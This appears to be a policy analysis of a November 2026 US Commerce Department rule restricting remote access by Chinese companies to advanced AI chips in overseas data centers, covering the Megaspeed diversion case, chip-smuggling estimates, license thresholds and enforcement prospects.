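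The Commerce and Justice departments gave their own account of the case in a joint statement, which ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) summarizes:

- In 2024, the Commerce Department opened an investigation into possible export violations by Megaspeed.
- In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company.
- In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. American agents and Singapore's police inspected the company's sites and interviewed its former head.
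- The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

The departments promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", so they had apparently not established any by mid-November 2026. Singapore's government has separately investigated possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia.

Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before BIS restricted the rental business. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that the Commerce Department was late to act on Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China during a trade truce, and said he understood both sides.

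The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies do not usually announce that other departments wrote their regulations, so it looks as if Bessent's side won the argument and wanted people to know. Commerce also had something to gain, since The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported four days earlier that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

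### How many restricted chips reached China

The largest public estimate, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, is that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, 2026). At 500,000 chips per gigawatt, the ratio used earlier for Abu Dhabi, that would be about 750,000 of the newest chips. The number could be quite different for a mix of older ones.

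They say that factories in Asia ship many more GPUs than known data centers outside China contain. They also cite customs data in which China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. That ratio is less striking than it sounds, because China records where a server was made while Taiwan records where it was first shipped. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. The customs category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China.

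The prices are better evidence, because servers in the Indonesian and Malaysian trade data cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than most ordinary servers. BIS's policy of considering H200 licenses covers only chips that leave from the United States, so a shipment of AI servers from Malaysia to China probably had no license. Nanos and colleagues put the value of such shipments at $11 billion or more in 2026. Their 1.5-gigawatt estimate is hard for outsiders to check because they sell the detailed data behind it to subscribers.

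They also believe the largest source of diverted chips is the United States. If they are right, license requirements for five foreign countries will miss much of the smuggling.

### The inquiries into Nvidia

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. The board unanimously reinstated him as chief executive, president and director on November 23, according to *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026).

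Trump had called for Huang's reinstatement. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Trump, citing the attorney general, said officials knew of nothing illegal that Huang had done, but that he also wanted Nvidia to keep investigating its own compliance with export controls. Several congressional investigations into the suspected diversion of Nvidia's chips are also continuing. Three House committees scheduled an interview with Huang for the week after his return, according to *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026).

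Trump said of the vote that the board "decided to do what we wanted them to do." His administration also decides on export licenses for Nvidia's chips and is investigating one of the company's former customers. No public evidence shows that this has affected the licensing decisions or the investigation, but it helps explain why many in Congress want to write chip conditions into law.

### When a data center needs a license

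BIS requires an exporter to have a license to deliver chips if it knows that they will go to a data center that gives companies from Macau or Country Group D:5 access to more than 12 million TPP. A company is from one of those places if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The data center can be anywhere abroad, including in a close ally such as Germany. The license requirement applies to the delivery of the chips. BIS did not declare that renting out a chip is an export, although AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) summarizes the rule that way.

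An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals the performance of roughly 760 H100s. About 200 GB300s, which would fit in three server racks, would also reach it.

Suppose a Malaysian company has 3,000 H100s in Johor and rents 500 of them to a developer from Shenzhen. Those 500 chips total 7.9 million TPP (500 × 15,800), which is below the threshold. If the developer rents 300 more, the total rises to 12.6 million and the data center crosses the threshold.

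Moving the extra 300 chips to another building might not help, because BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the Malaysian company ran a second site in Indonesia as part of the same system, the 800 chips would still count together.

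Operators with several small Chinese customers should probably add up those customers' access too, because Morrison Foerster describes the threshold in terms of access for "companies" from these places. Wiley's summary, however, refers to "an entity".

Once the site in Johor crosses the threshold, new deliveries to it need a license if the seller knows about the Chinese customer. Read literally, the rule covers even chips meant for a bank in Kuala Lumpur, because the test depends on which data center will use the chips. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

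The requirement also covers chips that arrived before the operator had any Chinese customers. If a data center later starts supplying more than 12 million TPP to such companies, its owner or operator needs a license for the change. BIS can require this because its regulations already treat a new use of an item within the same foreign country as a "transfer". BIS also ruled out the usual exemption for foreign products with little American content, so the rule still covers a controlled chip built into a Malaysian server.

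### What the threshold catches

A data center with 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the training threshold in the diffusion framework, so BIS set its limit far below the size of a cluster for training the most advanced models. BIS says it wants to prevent such models from being trained or run for military and intelligence purposes, including cyberattacks and weapons development.

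The low limit makes it harder to split a large training run among small data centers. To reach 10²⁶ operations in six months, a Chinese developer would need about 16,000 H100s, spread across more than 20 sites if each stayed just below the limit. If the developer used those sites to train one model, BIS could argue that they were linked.

Running a finished model is much easier to split across sites than training one, because each site can answer users' questions on its own. A Chinese chatbot company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators without any of them needing a license under this part of the rule. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train more at home and run models overseas.

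BIS also exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses videos on a social network or products in an online store. It said these do not pose the same threat. The exemption matters a lot to ByteDance and Alibaba, which both run large services of this kind. It will also be hard to police, because the same GPUs can rank videos and train a language model on the same day, and the operator may see only that they are in use. BIS would need records of the customer's software, or at least an operator willing to check what the customer is running.

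If a Chinese company already rents more than the threshold, the data centers it rents from have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". ByteDance has used a site in Malaysia with 36,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, roughly 100 times the threshold. Unless ByteDance uses the chips only for recommendations, its supplier will probably need a license to continue providing them.

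BIS's threat to restrict what the data center can buy later is strong against a company that needs new chips every year but weak against one that is content with the chips it has. Operators may also dispute whether their past rentals broke any rule, since Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable".

BIS will decide license applications case by case, without the presumption of denial that it applies when a Chinese company wants its own advanced chips in Malaysia. On paper, renting chips is therefore still easier than owning them, but how strict the rule is in practice will depend on licensing decisions that BIS must mostly keep confidential.

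This control does not cover data centers in the United States, because chips that stay in the country are never exported. SemiAnalysis notes that a Chinese company can still legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad. The US government can easily inspect such a site, but if the danger comes from what a Chinese developer trains, it makes little difference whether the chips are in Malaysia or the United States.

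### Five more countries

The second part of the rule applies even if a data center has no Chinese customers. Anyone who sends advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a license, because BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips will be diverted from there. Lutnick can add countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Shipments already on their way on November 19 can arrive without the new license until December 21 if they meet certain conditions.

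The requirement does not apply to buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the shipment. Microsoft can therefore keep adding chips to a data center in Johor, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply to get the same ones.

The security argument for this difference is that BIS can punish American companies without another government's help, which was also the argument for starting with American companies in the UAE. But American companies, like foreign ones, can fail to notice that a customer is a front for someone else. The exemption gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage whether or not they check their customers better than foreign companies do. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter (Gayed, 2026), describes the exemption as a "carve-out" for the largest of them.

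The remote-access control still applies despite the exemption. If Microsoft's site in Johor rented 800 H100s to a company from Shenzhen, new chips for that site would need a license like anyone else's.

Including Southeast Asian countries is easier to defend than including Brazil. Megaspeed used data centers in Malaysia, officials had considered controls on Malaysia and Thailand since 2025, and the suspicious prices in the trade data come from Malaysia and Indonesia. Huawei's interest in selling AI chips in Latin America is a reason to compete in Brazil, but it does not show that Nvidia chips are being sent from Brazil to China. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) also questions how BIS chose the five.

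### Chips that Chinese companies design themselves

A company that cannot buy or rent Nvidia's chips could try to design its own and have TSMC make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) already required a factory to presume that an advanced logic chip was a controlled AI chip for data centers. A factory could overcome this presumption if, for example, BIS had approved the designer or the finished chip had too few transistors to be a powerful AI processor.

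The November rule removes some of these options for designers that BIS has not approved, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. It targets designers from countries where AI chips need a license, which now include Singapore and Malaysia. The rule makes it harder for a Chinese company to set up a small design firm in Singapore and have it tell TSMC that an AI processor is a phone chip.

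Some honest designers will also face extra steps. A Malaysian startup with a legitimate phone chip may have to seek approval or a license, or wait while the factory checks its claims. BIS accepted this burden because a factory can make thousands of chips before anyone discovers what they are for.

### What BIS rescinded and what it kept

BIS removed the framework's worldwide license requirement, tiers, country caps and control on model weights, along with several of its license exceptions. BIS wrote, correctly, that it had never enforced the framework, but companies had planned around it for months.

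It kept two of the framework's lesser-known provisions, according to Morrison Foerster. One is a license exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which lets companies send controlled chips abroad for production work without applying for a license each time. This is useful in countries such as Malaysia, where factories assemble and test electronics for export.

BIS also kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The older version covered a chip made in Taiwan only if it went to certain groups of countries or to a company from Macau or a country in Group D:5. Brazil is not in those groups, so without the wider version BIS would have found it harder to control Taiwanese-made chips shipped there.

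The table compares the main terms of the January 2025 framework with those of the November 2026 rule.

| | January 2025 framework | November 2026 rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where chips need a license | Worldwide, with many exceptions | Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, Macau and five more countries, with exceptions |
| Limits on volume | Caps for countries and quotas for companies | No country caps |
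| American cloud companies | Vetting, security standards and limits on the share of chips abroad | Exempt in the five countries if the exporter reports |
| Renting to Chinese companies | Validated companies needed permission if the customer trained a model above 10²⁶ operations | License above 12 million TPP, for training or running models |
| Guards, staff vetting and yearly outside assessments | Required of validated companies | No general standard |
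| Customer checks | Required of validated companies | Required of chip exporters, data centers and foreign factories |
| Model weights | Export license and storage standards for the most advanced closed models | No specific control |
| Testing of models | Not required | Not required |

India, Poland and Switzerland gain the most from the change. All three were in the framework's middle tier, with a cap of about 50,000 H100s each, and most buyers there now need no license. Small buyers in Malaysia are worse off. Under the framework, a university in Kuala Lumpur could have received 1,700 H100s a year without a license, but it now apparently needs one for even a single H100.

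Under the framework, companies could get more chips if they protected them. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025), a summary for traders, described this as access for those willing to accept "certain safety and security mitigations". In the November rule, BIS focuses mainly on who the customer is. A Malaysian data center with excellent customer records but weak protection against hackers would have failed the framework's test for validated companies, but could pass the new customer checks.

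BIS could still ask for better security when it grants individual licenses. Before November 2026, Nvidia did not need a license to sell chips to most Malaysian buyers. Now it does, so BIS can attach conditions to those sales. Requiring FedRAMP High or an outside audit in every large license for the five countries could restore much of the old protection there, but it would not cover data centers in India or Poland, or those of the exempt American companies.

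BIS could also return to the 2024 version of its validated end-user program for data centers, which *Export License Exception Expanded* described as a way to ensure high standards of physical security and cybersecurity. Now that chips for Singapore need a license, a careful operator there would have a reason to join, since approval would save it from applying for a license for every order.

### Industry's objections

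The rule has already disrupted business in Southeast Asia. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list, and Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. SemiAnalysis also cites reports that banks have paused loans and that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. It has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule came out.

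BIS wanted some of this. The owner of a data center built for Chinese tenants should find it harder to borrow, because its main customers may have to leave in February. But the halted shipments apparently also affect buyers who have no Chinese customers and could get a license. The American server executive who complained that the new rules risk "vilifying an entire region" has a point about these buyers. The damage should shrink if BIS approves ordinary orders quickly. If it takes the full 90 days for each one, many customers will buy from the exempt American cloud companies instead.

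Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the 12 million TPP threshold and the counting of linked data centers. The threshold is fixed in TPP, so it takes fewer chips to reach it with each new generation. It takes about 2,400 A100s, but only 200 GB300s. If chips keep improving at this rate, a single rack could cross the threshold within a few years. Almost all modern data centers are networked with each other, so operators need to know how much cooperation makes two sites "linked".

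BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" because Chinese companies already needed a license to receive the chips. That is a good argument for the policy, but its legal basis is less certain. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy institute IAPS, says that export controls "do not clearly reach" rented computing power and that Congress should settle the matter. BIS reduced the legal risk by regulating deliveries and changes of use instead of the rental itself. An operator could still argue that it exports or transfers nothing when a customer in Shenzhen logs in to a computer in Johor.

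The rule may also help Huawei in Malaysia, whose government was leaning toward Huawei's chips even before it needed American permission to buy Nvidia's. Malaysian companies that want to compete with Microsoft now need permission too. Supporters of the rule can answer that Huawei has few chips to spare and that American companies can keep supplying the region with cloud services, but these answers won't satisfy a government that wants to own its computers.

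### Can BIS enforce it?

The obvious way around the rule is to hide the customer. A Chinese developer could set up a company in Singapore under a local director, rent 5,000 H100s in Thailand and log in from Shenzhen. This would be illegal without a license because the rule covers "direct or indirect" access, but someone would have to discover the arrangement, and checks on the chips' location would not reveal it.

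Operators are best placed to know who is using their chips. They can see where customers log in from, who pays the bills and whether a new company with three employees is asking for a very large cluster. They also earn money from the rental. The Bureau of Industry and Security already requires checks on remote users for H200 sales to China. The November rule extends the same basic approach to data centers in countries that inspectors can visit.

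It is unclear how often they will visit. Commerce agents needed Singapore's police to inspect Megaspeed, and more than two years after it began, the investigation had produced no public result. BIS now has to handle license applications for five more countries, judge which customers are fronts and check whether systems described as recommender systems really are. In 2025, before BIS had any of this work, a former intelligence officer wrote that even ten intelligence staff would make a real difference to the agency.

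BIS seems to be counting on foreign governments to do part of the enforcement. It says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new chip controls or a worse status under export rules. It has also threatened to blacklist the companies involved. Singapore will probably take these threats seriously because it depends heavily on trade. Malaysia faces a harder choice because policing Chinese tenants would drive away customers who pay for its data centers, and in return Malaysia would only keep access to chips that now need a license anyway.

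Suppliers may do more than governments to enforce the rule. Nvidia can refuse to sell to an operator that will not name its customers, and Dell and the banks have already shown that they want to take little risk. Refusing a sale costs suppliers almost nothing during a shortage, because another buyer is waiting. Once chips are plentiful again, sellers will have more reason to accept doubtful answers about who the customers are, and BIS will need its own inspectors.
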